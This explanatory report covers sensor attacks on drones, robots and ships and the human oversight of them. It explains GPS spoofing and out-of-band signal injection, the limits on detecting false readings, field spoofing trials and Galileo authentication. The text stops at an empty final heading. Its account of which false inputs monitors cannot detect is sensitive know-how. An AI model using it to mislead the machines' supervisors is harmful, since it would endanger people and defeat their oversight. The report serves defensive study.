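# Signals that robots sense and people cannot: sensor attacks and human oversight of embodied AI

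## Robot sensors, signals people cannot sense, and human supervisors

Robots, drones and driverless cars find their way with sensors, many of which respond to radio waves, laser light, ultrasound or electromagnetic fields that people cannot perceive. In a sensor attack, someone uses a physical signal to make a sensor's output false or useless. These attacks concern human oversight as well as computer security, because most of these machines have a human supervisor who is responsible for noticing when the machine goes wrong and stepping in.

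In *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, Elfar, Zhu and colleagues built a simulation in which an operator supervises a fleet of drones that fly themselves from target to target. A map shows each drone at the position its GPS receiver reports, and a second panel shows live video from whichever drone the operator selects. In some runs, an attacker falsifies a drone's GPS position, so its icon keeps following the planned path while the drone itself is somewhere else. The map looks normal, and the video shows ordinary roads and buildings, but not the ones at the drone's reported position. Operators who were asked to compare the two panels usually judged correctly whether they matched, but an operator who watches only the map cannot detect the attack.

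Whether a supervisor can catch a false reading therefore depends on which parts of the process the supervisor can see. The process begins inside the sensor.

### From a physical stimulus to a movement

*SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a review by Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), gives the fullest account of how sensors can be misled. It divides a modern sensor into four parts. A transducer responds to a physical stimulus and converts it into a weak electrical signal; in a microphone, for instance, a thin membrane moves with the air. A conditioning circuit amplifies that signal, filters out noise and digitizes the result. A communication interface passes the digital output, called the reading, to the machine, and a power supply powers the other three parts.

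The early stages of this chain are hard to protect. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2020) point out in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* that cryptography has mostly solved secure communication between digital components, but that no method authenticates the measurement itself. A drone's computer can use cryptography to verify that a reading came unaltered from the drone's own gyroscope, which measures rotation, but not that the drone was really rotating.

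Embodied AI, which senses and acts in the physical world, usually turns sensor readings into actions in stages. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes these stages for driverless cars and other machines. In a driverless car, localization software estimates where the car is, perception software identifies what surrounds it, and prediction software estimates what other road users will do next. A planner then chooses a path, and a controller converts the path into steering and braking. Some newer robots merge several of these stages in a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements.

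An early mistake can affect every later step. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a misclassified object that leads to flawed reasoning, then to an unsafe plan and a dangerous action. Feng and colleagues add that in a moving machine, unlike in a purely digital system, physical dynamics can amplify an error before anything corrects it.

Still, a bad reading need not produce a bad movement. Most robots work in a closed loop, in which the controller compares the reading with the intended state, acts to shrink the difference, and then takes a new reading. According to Xiao and colleagues, this makes them fairly resistant to noise, and drones in flight ignore most rapid disturbances of their rotation sensors. A steady falsehood is worse. Suppose a drone should hover at position *x\**, its true position is *x*, and its reading is *x + d*, where *d* is a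 constant false offset. The controller keeps correcting until the reading equals the target:

*x + d = x\**, and so *x = x\* − d*.

The drone comes to rest displaced by the full offset, in the opposite direction, and the controller detects no remaining error. The operator's map can therefore look perfect, and the better the controller works, the more closely the icon follows the plan.

Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012) showed the first part of this correction in a flight test, described in *Drone Hack*. They sent false GPS signals to a small helicopter drone that was hovering automatically. The drone's reported position moved away from the hover point, so its flight controller flew it the other way. A safety pilot stood by to keep the drone from drifting out of control.

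Errors can also build up. A gyroscope measures the rate of turning, so the machine has to add up the readings over time to estimate its heading. A constant error of one degree per second puts the heading off by sixty degrees after a minute, unless another sensor corrects it.

Sensor fusion combines readings from several sensors into one estimate, so a false reading may stand out against true ones. This works only if enough sensors still report correctly, and Xiao and colleagues cite two studies in which falsifying a single influential sensor still shifted the combined estimate. Neural networks that interpret images or laser scans can often tolerate limited corruption of their input, but the link between a disturbed reading and the network's output is so opaque that a given disturbance may have no effect or may make the network miss an obstacle.

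### Spoofing, jamming and out-of-band responses

Jamming drowns out a sensor so that it gives no useful reading, and spoofing makes it give a false reading that looks genuine. Livingstone (2026), in *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO*, explains that jamming overwhelms a satellite receiver with noise until it can no longer fix its position, while spoofing supplies a stronger, counterfeit signal that the receiver accepts. Livingstone also reports Lithuania's account that Russian spoofing has steered Ukrainian strike drones off course and into NATO airspace.

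Missing and false positions present very different problems for the supervisor. Software can easily show that a position is missing, but a false position has the same form as a true one. The GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024), which studied the problem in aviation, analyzes the effects of unavailable and contaminated receivers separately and lists a corrupted receiver that appears normal as a distinct concern.

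Some attacks exploit a sensor's out-of-band responses, which are its reactions to signals that its designers did not mean it to measure. Xiao and colleagues write the intended relation between stimulus *x* and reading *y* as *y = f(x)*, and call it in-band. They distinguish two types of out-of-band response.

An out-of-range response occurs when a sensor reacts to the right kind of signal at a strength or frequency it was not designed to measure. Light above a certain intensity saturates an optical sensor, so its output stays at the maximum whatever the scene contains. Microphones are designed for audible sound, roughly 20 to 20,000 vibrations per second, but they also respond to ultrasound, which is above that range. Their circuits can convert the ultrasound into what looks like ordinary sound in the recording, even though people in the room hear nothing. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen give a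 similar example of cameras, which are meant to record visible light but can also respond to infrared.

In a cross-field response, a sensor reacts to a kind of signal it was not designed to measure. Inertial sensors, the chips that measure acceleration or rotation, contain tiny moving structures with a natural frequency of vibration. Sound near that frequency can shake them, and the chip then registers motion that is not happening. Laser light of varying intensity can move a microphone's membrane so that it records sounds that nobody made. Wires inside a device can act as accidental antennas, adding radio energy to the electrical signal that carries the measurement. Xiao and colleagues use *g(z)* for the unintended output that an outside signal *z* produces, which adds to the true output or distorts it.

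An attacker could devise endless different signals, but there are only a limited number of routes by which they can affect a sensor's reading. Xiao and colleagues sort physical signals into seven kinds (acoustic, optical, mechanical, thermal, magnetic, electromagnetic and electrical) and examine which kinds a sensor's parts can convert into which others. A signal can affect a reading only if a chain of these conversions turns it into an electrical signal. Many chains are too weak to matter. For example, inertial chips rarely react to ordinary radio interference, and the review found no attack that used heat.

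Manufacturers test their sensors mostly with the signals the sensors are meant for, so datasheets usually omit how they respond to out-of-band signals. A supervisor, or even the engineer who assembles the robot, may have no way to know that a particular component reacts to a certain sound.

False GPS and LiDAR signals belong in a separate class because they imitate the signals these sensors are built to receive. LiDAR measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and it cannot distinguish the right kind of false pulse from a reflection. Both reviews therefore leave these attacks out of the out-of-band category. Xiao and colleagues exclude LiDAR spoofing as in-band, and Giechaskiel and Rasmussen exclude the overpowering of GPS because it uses an interface intended for communication. A designer can try to shield a gyroscope from sound, which it does not need in order to work, but shielding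 a satellite receiver from everything that resembles a satellite signal would also block the real signals.

A signal is hidden if it affects a sensor but people nearby cannot sense it, whether or not it is out-of-band. Counterfeit GPS is in-band and hidden, because people cannot sense radio waves. Audible sound that shakes an inertial sensor is out-of-band, but a bystander may hear it.

The two families also differ in how much they are used outside the laboratory. GPS spoofing now interferes with real flights. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen wrote in 2020 that researchers had openly conducted out-of-band attacks only in laboratories, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge continuing doubts about how practical many of these attacks are in real settings.

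### Signal, reading and behavior

A supervisor might observe the signal that reaches the sensor, the reading that the sensor produces, or the behavior of the machine. Seeing one of these often does not give the supervisor a good idea of the others.

When a drone receives a false GPS signal, people cannot sense the signal, and the supervisor's map looks normal because it shows the reported position. Only the drone's behavior is wrong, and the map does not show it. To discover the error, the supervisor needs an independent view of the scene, one that does not come through the GPS sensor. The video panel in Elfar and colleagues' simulation provides one because the camera films from the drone's actual location.

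People beside a robot cannot feel electromagnetic interference with its camera, but the interference may leave visible stripes across the picture. These stripes may appear while the robot is still behaving properly, so a supervisor who watches the robot and not its video would miss this clue.

Robots can also misbehave without a hostile signal. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2025) describes a display in Durham in which one of 540 drones climbed out of formation to 196 meters, beyond the flight's boundary. Its motors cut out automatically and it fell into a hedge. The operator, the software developers and the manufacturer agreed that vibration, possibly from a worn motor, had corrupted the drone's estimates of position and height. The software calculated that the drone was descending and applied thrust to climb. From the ground, this would look much like spoofing. Feng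 and colleagues make the same point about LiDAR, where a hostile laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can trigger the same failure. A machine's visible misbehavior may be enough reason to stop it, but it is poor evidence of the cause.

Sometimes the machine's own software reveals a false reading. The Aviation Safety Network's *Incident ST Engineering Aerospace DrN-35LS, Monday 19 February 2024* describes a drone whose second satellite receiver began giving the wrong latitude, again because of a fault and not an attack. A cross-check failed, an error message followed, and the drone switched to a mode in which it landed where it was, over the sea. Despite the warning, the pilot, who was at a remote site, made an error while trying to take control, and the drone sank.

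### On the scene, at a screen, and afterwards

What a supervisor can observe depends heavily on where and when they supervise. Research has been slow to address this. *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (2025) notes that spoofing research has focused on technical detection and often overlooks the people who make the decisions. It helps to distinguish three positions a supervisor can be in.

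| Supervisor | Signal | Reading | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the scene | Only if people can sense it | Often not in view | Seen directly |
| At a remote screen | Not in view | Seen as the display presents it | Seen only through sensors |
| Reviewing logs | Only if an instrument recorded it | Available in detail, if recorded | Reconstructed afterwards |

The safety pilot in the test by Shepard and colleagues was in the first position. A person who can see a drone leave its hover point does not need to know what its receiver reports or that anyone is transmitting. Watching the drone directly gives the strongest independent view available, but it requires someone to be close by, and much of the appeal of autonomous machines is that they can work without a person nearby.

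Remote supervisors can watch distant machines, and several at once, but they learn about the machines' behavior only through the machines' own sensors or someone else's, so much depends on what the designers chose to show on the screen. In December 2025, an experimental drone on Salisbury Plain, a military training area in England, flew out of its permitted zone after a fault in its navigation module. The operator ended the flight after confirming that the drone was over a safe area. According to AAIB's *Experimental Drone Variant 4J* (2026), the operator later changed the interface to alert the remote pilot clearly when position data are anomalous.

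People who review logs after a flight have more time and data than live supervisors. They can look for contradictions that no one would catch live, such as a reported position that does not fit the drone's measured speed and direction. *Researchers test AI to detect GPS spoofing in drones* (Harrison, 2026) describes how a team at East Texas A&M University used records from 96 real flights, 54 of them under controlled spoofing, to test whether movement data alone could reveal a false position. A review after the flight cannot prevent an accident that has already happened, but it may prevent later ones. It also does not always find the full cause. The operator of the Salisbury Plain drone recovered the wreckage and traced the failure to the navigation module, but could not determine whether the hardware or the software was at fault.

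## What theory says about detecting false sensor readings

A machine can check a sensor reading only against other information, such as another sensor's reading or a prediction based on earlier readings. Control theorists have worked out the limits of such checks, which depend largely on the number of sensors.

### Counting sensors

Suppose *n* sensors measure the same quantity perfectly, except that up to *q* of them may be false. If *n > q*, at least one reading is true, and any false value will disagree with it. If *q* equals *n*, all the readings can be false and still agree. Recovering the true value requires *n > 2q*, because then the true readings always outnumber the false ones and the majority is right. With fewer sensors, the false readings can match or outnumber the true ones, and no one can tell from the readings alone which are true.

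Suppose a delivery robot has three position sensors that read 100, 100 and 140 meters from its depot. If at most one sensor can be false, the robot is at 100 meters. If two can be false, the disagreement still shows that something is wrong, but the two matching readings may be the false ones. If all three can be false, they might all read 140 while the robot stands at 100, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

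If five sensors read 100, 100, 100, 140 and 140, and at most two are false, the robot can determine that it is at 100 meters. If three may be false, it again cannot determine its position. For each additional false sensor, a designer needs one more sensor to detect the false readings or two more to correct them.

Even true readings differ slightly from one another. Suppose the five sensors read 99, 100, 101, 140 and 140. Their average is 116, which is far from every reading, but their median is 101. If at most two of the five readings are false, the median lies within the range of the true ones, however extreme the false values are. *Fully Distributed Resilient State Estimation based on Distributed Median Solver* (2020) uses this property to estimate a system's state across a network of sensors.

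Normal measurement error also makes disagreement between sensors harder to recognize. The method in *Secure Set-based State Estimation for Safety-Critical Applications under Adversarial Attacks on Sensors* (2023) converts each reading into a range that must contain the true value if the sensor has not been attacked. If genuine readings are off by at most 5 meters, readings of 100 and 112 give ranges of 95 to 105 and 107 to 117. These ranges do not overlap, so at least one reading is false. If the second reading were 108, its range would be 103 to 113, which overlaps the first, so the reading could be genuine or false.

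Most machines carry sensors that measure different things, so counting the sensors can overstate how many false ones a monitor can handle. *Linear system security* (Tang, Kuijper and colleagues, 2017) instead defines a "security index", *δ*, as the smallest number of sensors that an attacker would have to falsify to make one normal behavior of the system look like another. A monitor can always detect false readings on fewer than *δ* sensors and can always correct them on fewer than *δ/2*. If each sensor alone is enough to work out everything about the system, *δ* equals the number of sensors, *n*, and the simple counting rule applies. In the paper's example, a system has seven sensors but an index of five, so a monitor can correct false readings on up to two sensors and detect them on up to four, but might miss them on five. The idea comes from coding theory, where a similar measure determines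 how many garbled symbols in a message a receiver can detect or correct.

### Machines that move

A moving machine needs to know its state, meaning the quantities, such as position and speed, from which a model can predict what it will do next. Working out the state when some sensors are false is called secure state estimation. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, describe the problem with two equations:

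*x(t+1) = A x(t)* and *y(t) = C x(t) + e(t)*.

Here *x* is the state, *A* describes how it changes from one moment to the next, *y* is the set of readings, and *C* describes how the sensors respond to the state. The errors *e* are zero for accurate sensors and can take any value for false ones. The machine's own commands can be left out because they are known and their effect can be subtracted.

Fawzi and colleagues proved that an estimator can always recover such a machine's state despite *q* false sensors if and only if every two different starting states would produce different readings, at some point, on more than *2q* sensors. If only *2q* sensors distinguish two states, half of them may give readings that match one state and half readings that match the other. Either state is then possible with only *q* false sensors, so the estimator cannot tell which is correct.

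Consider a drone that moves in a straight line at constant speed, with three position sensors and two speed sensors. If two such drones fly at the same speed from different starting points, their speed sensors read the same, so only the three position sensors can tell them apart. The number of sensors that can tell them apart must be more than twice the number of false sensors, so the drone can tolerate one false sensor but not two. If all five were position sensors, it could tolerate two.

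No system of this type can tolerate false readings from half or more of its sensors, because several states then fit the same measurements, as *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) explains. Fawzi and colleagues also showed that almost all systems, in a mathematical sense, reach the highest tolerance below that limit, which is two sensors out of five. The drone above is an exception because its speed sensors carry no information about where it started, and exceptions of this kind are easy to build. Measuring for longer can raise the tolerance only until the number of measurements over time equals the number of quantities in the state.

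It is also hard to compute how many false sensors a given system can tolerate. The straightforward method may have to examine every combination of sensors, about a million for 20 sensors. The ideal estimator, which searches for the smallest set of false sensors that would explain the data, is also impractical for large systems. Fawzi and colleagues therefore propose a faster estimator that minimizes the total size of the discrepancies, though it guarantees the right answer only under stricter conditions.

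### Comparing a reading with a prediction

Software can also use the model to predict each reading and subtract the prediction from the actual reading. The difference is called the residual. Noise, gusts of wind and small errors in the model keep the residual from being exactly zero even when the sensor readings are genuine, so the software raises an alarm only when the residual exceeds a threshold.

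A lower threshold catches smaller false offsets but causes more false alarms. Suppose a drone checks its position once a second, and its residuals without an attack follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 meters. For each threshold, the table shows how often false alarms would occur and how large a sudden false offset would have to be for a single check to catch it 95 percent of the time.

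| Threshold | False alarms | Smallest offset caught 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m | About 164 an hour | 7.3 m |
| 6 m | About 10 an hour | 9.3 m |
| 8 m | One every 4 hours or so | 11.3 m |
| 10 m | One every 20 days or so | 13.3 m |

No supervisor could investigate 164 alarms an hour, but a threshold high enough to make the alarm credible also lets larger errors through. Less noisy sensors can reduce both the number of false alarms and the size of the errors that go undetected. If the standard deviation were 1 meter, every distance in the table would halve and the number of false alarms would stay the same. Software can also average several residuals to reduce the noise, but this delays the alarm. If the drone's residuals include more extreme values than a bell curve predicts, the designer would need a higher threshold to get the same number of false alarms, and larger errors would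 go undetected than the table shows.

If the noise has a known maximum, a test can give firmer guarantees. *On Redundant Observability* (Lee, Shim and Eun, 2018) sets the threshold at the maximum noise multiplied by the square root of the number of sensors. Noise alone can never exceed this threshold, so an alarm proves that some reading is false. If no alarm sounds, a reading may still be false, but the error in the estimate is limited. For four sensors that measure the same position with at most 1 meter of noise, one of which may be false, the paper's formulas give a threshold of 2 meters. If no alarm sounds, the estimated position is off by at most 3 meters and the false reading by at most 6. Doubling the maximum noise doubles all these distances.

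If software predicts a robot's position from sensor readings that were already false, the next false reading may closely match the prediction.

### Errors that the readings cannot reveal

Some false inputs cannot be reliably detected from sensor readings, whatever the alarm threshold. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) analyzes linear systems, in which effects add together. It calls a false input undetectable if the system could have produced the same readings in normal operation. A monitor that uses only the readings must respond the same way in both cases, so it will either miss the attack or raise an alarm during normal operation.

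The simplest case is the hovering drone from the previous section, which had only a satellite receiver to determine its position. Because its only sensor may give false readings, *n* and *q* are both one, so even detection is not guaranteed.

Pasqualetti and colleagues examined whether better monitors could overcome the limit. A monitor that compares only readings taken at the same instant is the easiest to mislead. One that also uses the system's motion over time is much harder to mislead, because a false input has to fit the physics at every moment. It may also need fewer sensors. Monitors can also add small test signals to the system's inputs and check for the expected response. This exposes some attacks, such as the replay of old recordings, but it does not remove the limit. In a linear system, the response to the test signal is added to the readings, so an input that was already undetectable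 remains so.

The proof assumes a worst-case attacker who knows the system's design, knows its exact state at all times and has unlimited computing power. Pasqualetti and colleagues illustrated the result with power grids and a water network, and it does not show how often a real attacker could do something similar to a robot. The limit also depends on how many inputs are false. If five sensors measure the same position and at most four can be false, every combination of false readings is detectable. Designers can therefore use the mathematics to work out which sensors to add.

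### Where robots depart from the theory

These guarantees depend on an accurate model of the machine and a known limit on how many sensors can give false readings, but often neither is available for a robot.

Most of the theorems describe linear systems whose equations do not change. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, point out that robots have nonlinear dynamics, and that small differences in position, contact or material can greatly change the result of an action. For example, a gripper may hold an object or let it slip. They add that robots rarely pass information about uncertainty from perception to planning and control. In a residual test, a poor model makes residuals larger even when there is no attack, so the threshold must be higher. The problem is greater for a VLA model that works from camera images, because no short equation predicts what the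 next image should look like.

The theory requires a limit on how many sensors can be false. *Sparsity in control problems* (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) shows why extra data cannot replace this limit. Five sensors read at ten moments give 50 numbers, but if any of them may be false, there are 50 possible errors to work out as well as the state. Adding sensors or measuring for longer adds unknowns as fast as it adds data. In practice nobody knows how many sensors an attacker will reach, so the designer has to choose a limit. *Game Theoretical Approach to Sequential Hypothesis Test with Byzantine Sensors* (2019) shows that a system designed to tolerate more false sensors than it really faces performs worse than it could.

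Assuming a low limit is reasonable only if sensors fail more or less independently. Ballotta and colleagues justify the assumption partly by noting that the systems they consider are spread over large areas and that attackers have limited resources. This fits a power grid better than a drone, whose sensors may all sit within a meter of one another. Three satellite receivers on the same drone can all pick up the same counterfeit signal, so *q* should be three, and the additional receivers provide no guarantee. Two gyroscopes of the same model may react to the same sound. Combining different kinds of sensor makes a shared failure less likely but does not rule it out.

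Fawzi and colleagues also assume that the same sensors give false readings throughout, since an attacker usually needs time to take control of a sensor. This assumption fits an attacker who breaks into a sensor's electronics or data link. But a physical signal from outside could affect different sensors as a robot turns or moves past the signal's source.

### What a supervisor adds to the count

A person who sees only the machine's readings faces the same limit as the software. If the false readings match those of a normal flight, a supervisor who suspected them would have to suspect normal flights too. Skill and experience help only when the readings look odd.

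An independent view acts as an additional sensor. A drone with one satellite receiver has *n = 1*, and a supervisor who can also see where the drone is raises *n* to 2. If at most one of the two sources can be false, they will disagree whenever one is. Elfar and colleagues brought a human operator into their drone simulation for roughly this reason.

When two sources disagree, the supervisor cannot tell which one is wrong without a third source or a good reason to trust one of the two. Someone standing nearby often has such a reason, because a counterfeit radio signal does not affect eyesight.

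The supervisor's view must also be precise enough to reveal a false reading. Suppose the receiver is accurate to within 5 meters when no one is tampering with its signal, and the supervisor can place the drone to within 50 meters by looking for landmarks in its video. The two ranges overlap unless the positions differ by more than 55 meters, so the supervisor can prove only large errors.

Adding supervisors does not increase the number of independent information sources unless the new supervisors have sources of their own. For example, five people watching the same satellite-based map all depend on one receiver.

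## Field trials of false satellite positioning signals

Theory can show when a false reading would pass unnoticed, but not whether a real vehicle would follow one. A team led by Todd Humphreys at the University of Texas at Austin tested this openly with false satellite positioning signals, first in 2012 on the hovering helicopter drone described earlier and then in 2013 on a yacht.

### How a receiver computes its position

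Every navigation satellite broadcasts a message that gives its own position and the time of transmission. A receiver measures when the signal arrives and multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get a distance. The satellites carry atomic clocks, but the receiver's clock is cheap and slightly wrong, and an error of one millionth of a second changes every distance by 300 meters. Engineers call these uncorrected distances pseudoranges. For satellite *i*, the pseudorange is

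*ρᵢ = √[(x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)²] + c·b + εᵢ*.

The square root is the true distance between the satellite at *(xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ)* and the receiver at *(x, y, z)*. The receiver's clock error is *b*, the speed of light is *c*, and *εᵢ* covers small errors from the atmosphere and noise. The receiver must solve for its three coordinates and its clock error, so it needs at least four satellites. The calculation also gives very accurate time, so telephone networks and power grids use stationary satellite receivers.

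The receiver solves the same equations no matter who sent the signal, so a counterfeit signal with different timing or a different message produces a different answer. When all the false pseudoranges fit one false position, the solution looks as good as a true one.

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed threats to drone navigation in the IEEE survey *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Threats in UAV Navigation*. They explain that satellite signals travel more than 20,000 kilometers and can reach the antenna with a power of only about 10⁻¹⁶ watts, far below the receiver's own electrical noise. A receiver can find such a faint signal by searching for its known pattern. The patterns of civil signals are public so that anyone can make a receiver, but this also lets an attacker copy the format exactly. A transmitter on the ground is also much closer than the satellites, so its signal can easily be stronger.

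For decades, civil receivers could not cryptographically check where a signal came from. EE Times' *Expert, lawmakers at odds over GPS security* (2012) quoted Humphreys as calling civil GPS "the most popular unauthenticated protocol in the world."

### The drone, 2012

The Department of Homeland Security invited the Texas team to test a drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, and Shepard and colleagues did so on June 19, 2012. The drone was a university-owned helicopter about five feet long, which the team had not modified. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012), the team rehearsed in the university's stadium and overcame technical setbacks at White Sands before the demonstration worked.

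The false signals changed the drone's measured position and velocity. In the last three demonstrations, they made the drone appear to be rising while it hovered about 60 feet above the ground, so the flight controller sent it sharply downward.

The drone descended even though the false GPS signals did not affect its altimeter. Its software took height from the altimeter rather than GPS, but it still used the vertical speed from GPS to predict how the height would change between altimeter readings, so the false speed affected the height estimate. A designer who had checked only which sensor measured height might have thought that a false GPS signal could not make the drone climb or descend.

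Shepard and colleagues do not report what the ground controller's screen showed. If it displayed the software's estimate, it would have shown the drone at or above its assigned height while the drone was dropping. The safety pilot could see the drone itself. The team achieved only short-term control and described precise steering as difficult.

### The yacht, 2013

The yacht's master, Andrew Schofield, invited the researchers to run the trial. He had heard Humphreys present the drone research in March 2013 and realized that his navigation system might be vulnerable, according to The Daily Texan's *UT researchers hack yacht's GPS system* (2013). The owners also gave permission, according to iTnews' *Students hijack luxury yacht with GPS spoofing*. That June, the researchers joined the 213-foot *White Rose of Drachs* on its way from Monaco to Rhodes and ran the trial in international waters,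 about 30 miles off Italy.

UT Austin News' *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea* (2013) describes how a team falsified the position that a yacht's GPS receivers reported, so that the yacht appeared to have moved off its planned line. When the crew corrected the course, they actually steered the yacht off that line. After several corrections, it was on a parallel track hundreds of meters from the intended one.

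The electronic chart on the bridge showed the ship moving steadily in a straight line, and no alarm sounded. But the people on board could feel the ship turn and see its wake curve.

Software corrected the false error on the drone, but the crew corrected it on the yacht. Having a human in the control loop gave no protection because the crew steered by the same reading that an autopilot would have used. The correction did not look like a mistake, since wind and currents often push ships off course and a crew that has just ordered a turn expects to feel one. The wake and the ship's motion gave independent evidence of the turn, but a person had to compare them with the straight line on the chart to notice the conflict.

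### What the two trials can and cannot establish

The trials show that a real vehicle can follow a false satellite position, whether software or a crew steers it. In the yacht trial, the display looked normal throughout.

The two trials do not show how often such attacks happen elsewhere. Each involved a single vehicle whose owner had agreed to take part, and the yacht's master had invited the researchers, so neither trial measured how quickly an unsuspecting crew would notice. The equipment was on board the yacht throughout. Humphreys said in Inside GNSS's *GPS Spoofing Experiment Knocks Ship off Course* that the team could have done the same from miles away, but it did not try.

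Humphreys also said in 2013 that all commercial GPS receivers could be spoofed. That may not be true of receivers sold today, some of which have defenses that did not exist then.

### Newer trials in Norway

Newer field evidence is scarce because the law generally forbids transmitting interference on satellite navigation frequencies, as *Trends and Challenges in Next-Generation GNSS Interference Management* (2025) explains. The main exception is Jammertest, held on the Norwegian island of Andøya for a week each September. Norwegian authorities transmit hundreds of jamming and spoofing signals there so that companies and researchers can test their equipment.

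The European Space Agency's *Jammertest pumps up the jam in Norway* (2026) reports that simple receivers were constantly fooled during the September 2026 event. Phones showed their users in lakes or out at sea, a sports app recorded endless circles at impossible walking speeds, and smartwatches showed the wrong time. These errors would be obvious to a person who knew roughly where they were, but a supervisor watching a distant drone on a map may not have even a rough idea of the drone's true position.

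Some false readings develop slowly. TechSpot's *Norway spent 40 minutes convincing a helicopter's GPS it was flying* (2026) describes a test at the 2024 event in which the reported position of a fixed site moved out into the Norwegian Sea over about 40 minutes. To measure the effect on time, the researchers compared a clock set by the affected signals with one connected by optical fiber to a receiver outside the test area. The second clock, an independent reference of the kind a supervisor needs, revealed errors of nanoseconds.

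At the same event, tracking screens showed a rescue helicopter making tight, overlapping turns and a small plane tracing sharp, unnatural patterns, although neither aircraft flew those routes. The Norwegian results show that false signals can also mislead much newer receivers, but they do not repeat the Texas finding that such signals can change a vehicle's course.

The organizers know what they transmitted and when, so the event is also a good test of detectors. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* (2025) used it to validate a monitor built on a low-cost receiver. The monitor's alarm thresholds came entirely from data collected at Stanford University, so they were not tuned to the Norwegian signals. At the 2025 event, ESA's team collected more than 100 terabytes of data. According to ESA's *Navigating through interference at Jammertest*, manufacturers can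 now have the interference replayed to new equipment in a laboratory.

### Authenticating the signal

A month after the drone test, Humphreys (2012), in *Taking It to the House*, urged the US government to pay for adding a cryptographic signature to a civil GPS signal. He warned Congress that there was no quick or cheap fix and that even the best defenses were not foolproof.

Europe's Galileo system put its Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) into operation on July 24, 2025. OSNMA lets a receiver verify that a navigation message came from Galileo. The satellite sends each message with a short code computed from the message and a secret key, then reveals the key a little later. The receiver repeats the computation and checks that the codes match. A forger could use the revealed key to compute a valid code, but a receiver that knows roughly what time it is can reject a message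 sent that late. *How Galileo OSNMA helps counter GNSS spoofing* (European Commission, 2025) explains that OSNMA therefore requires a receiver's clock to be close to Galileo's.

Galileo's message authentication service, OSNMA, is free, and many existing receivers need only new software to use it. In earlier trials in Norway, receivers with OSNMA distinguished genuine Galileo messages from altered ones, according to ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing* (2026). Since December 2025, newly registered trucks and buses in the EU have had to carry a tachograph, the device that records driving times, with OSNMA. The service lets a receiver identify data that fail authentication, and the manufacturer has to decide what the receiver does next. OSNMA does not prevent spoofing or protect against jamming, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026).

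OSNMA authenticates the message, which supplies the satellite's position, but not the signal's arrival time, which supplies the pseudorange. If someone rebroadcasts a genuine signal with a short delay, the message still passes authentication, but the receiver calculates the wrong distance. OSNMA currently authenticates only Galileo's messages, so a receiver that combines Galileo with GPS may still use unauthenticated data. The operators plan to add authentication for GPS messages.

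Jamming can make authentication fail. Researchers at the Finnish Geospatial Research Institute recorded satellite signals in eastern Estonia during real jamming, and RNTF's *Galileo ONSMA impacted by jamming* (2026) reproduces their findings. The receiver never completely lost track of the satellites, but authentication failed for some of them, although no one was spoofing the signals. A supervisor who sees an authentication warning therefore cannot conclude that the position is counterfeit, because the receiver may only have failed to read the signature.

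A second Galileo service, the Signal Authentication Service, will guard against false arrival times by encrypting the signal that receivers use to measure distance. A forger without the secret key cannot generate the encrypted pattern in advance. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* (2025), civil receivers will download locked portions of the pattern instead of storing the secret key, and OSNMA keys released later will unlock those portions. The receiver can then check whether the signal it recorded contained the right pattern, so confirmation comes after a delay.

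On September 16, 2026, five Galileo satellites transmitted the encrypted signal for two hours, and receivers in Norway and the Netherlands computed their positions from it. ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* (2026) calls this the first real-world use of the signal for positioning. Validation is due in 2027, so drones cannot yet rely on the service. ESA expects the two services together to expose a wide range of spoofing attacks, but not all. Attackers without the encryption key cannot generate the signal, but they can copy and rebroadcast it. Neither service can restore a signal lost to jamming.

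### Checking where the signal comes from

A receiver with two or more antennas can detect counterfeit satellite signals sent from a single transmitter, because they all come from one place, while real satellites are spread across the sky. If two antennas are a distance *d* apart and a signal arrives at an angle *θ* to the line between them, it travels *d* cos *θ* farther to reach one than the other. Genuine signals from different parts of the sky give different values. If the signals from eight supposed satellites all give the same value, they are almost certainly counterfeit.

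Even two ordinary receivers can reveal that false signals come from a single transmitter if the receivers are far enough apart. Suppose one is at the bow of a ship and the other is at the stern, 40 meters away. Counterfeit signals from one source all travel the same extra distance to the second receiver, so every pseudorange there is longer by the same amount. In the range equation, this has the same effect as a larger clock error, so both receivers compute the same position despite being 40 meters apart. Zeng and colleagues review several methods that compare two receivers this way. The yacht in the Texas trial had two GPS antennas, but a second receiver helps only if something compares it with the first.

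An antenna array can also help against jamming, which authentication cannot do. It can combine the signals from its antennas to cancel nearly everything arriving from the jammer's direction while still receiving from elsewhere. This also weakens the signal from any real satellite in that direction, and an array of four antennas can block at most three directions. The check for spoofing is less reliable when reflections change a signal's apparent direction or when counterfeit signals come from several places.

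Cost and weight limit who can use these antennas. In 2013, the receiver expert Tom Stansell told Inside GNSS that a second antenna would be a trivial expense for a cruise ship. A small drone has little room for antennas and little spare computing power, which Zeng and colleagues list among the main obstacles to protecting drones. One cheaper design they describe adds a downward-facing antenna, which picks up jamming from the ground but not the satellite signals. Comparing its signal with the main antenna's can reveal a jammer without a full array.

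### Checks inside the receiver

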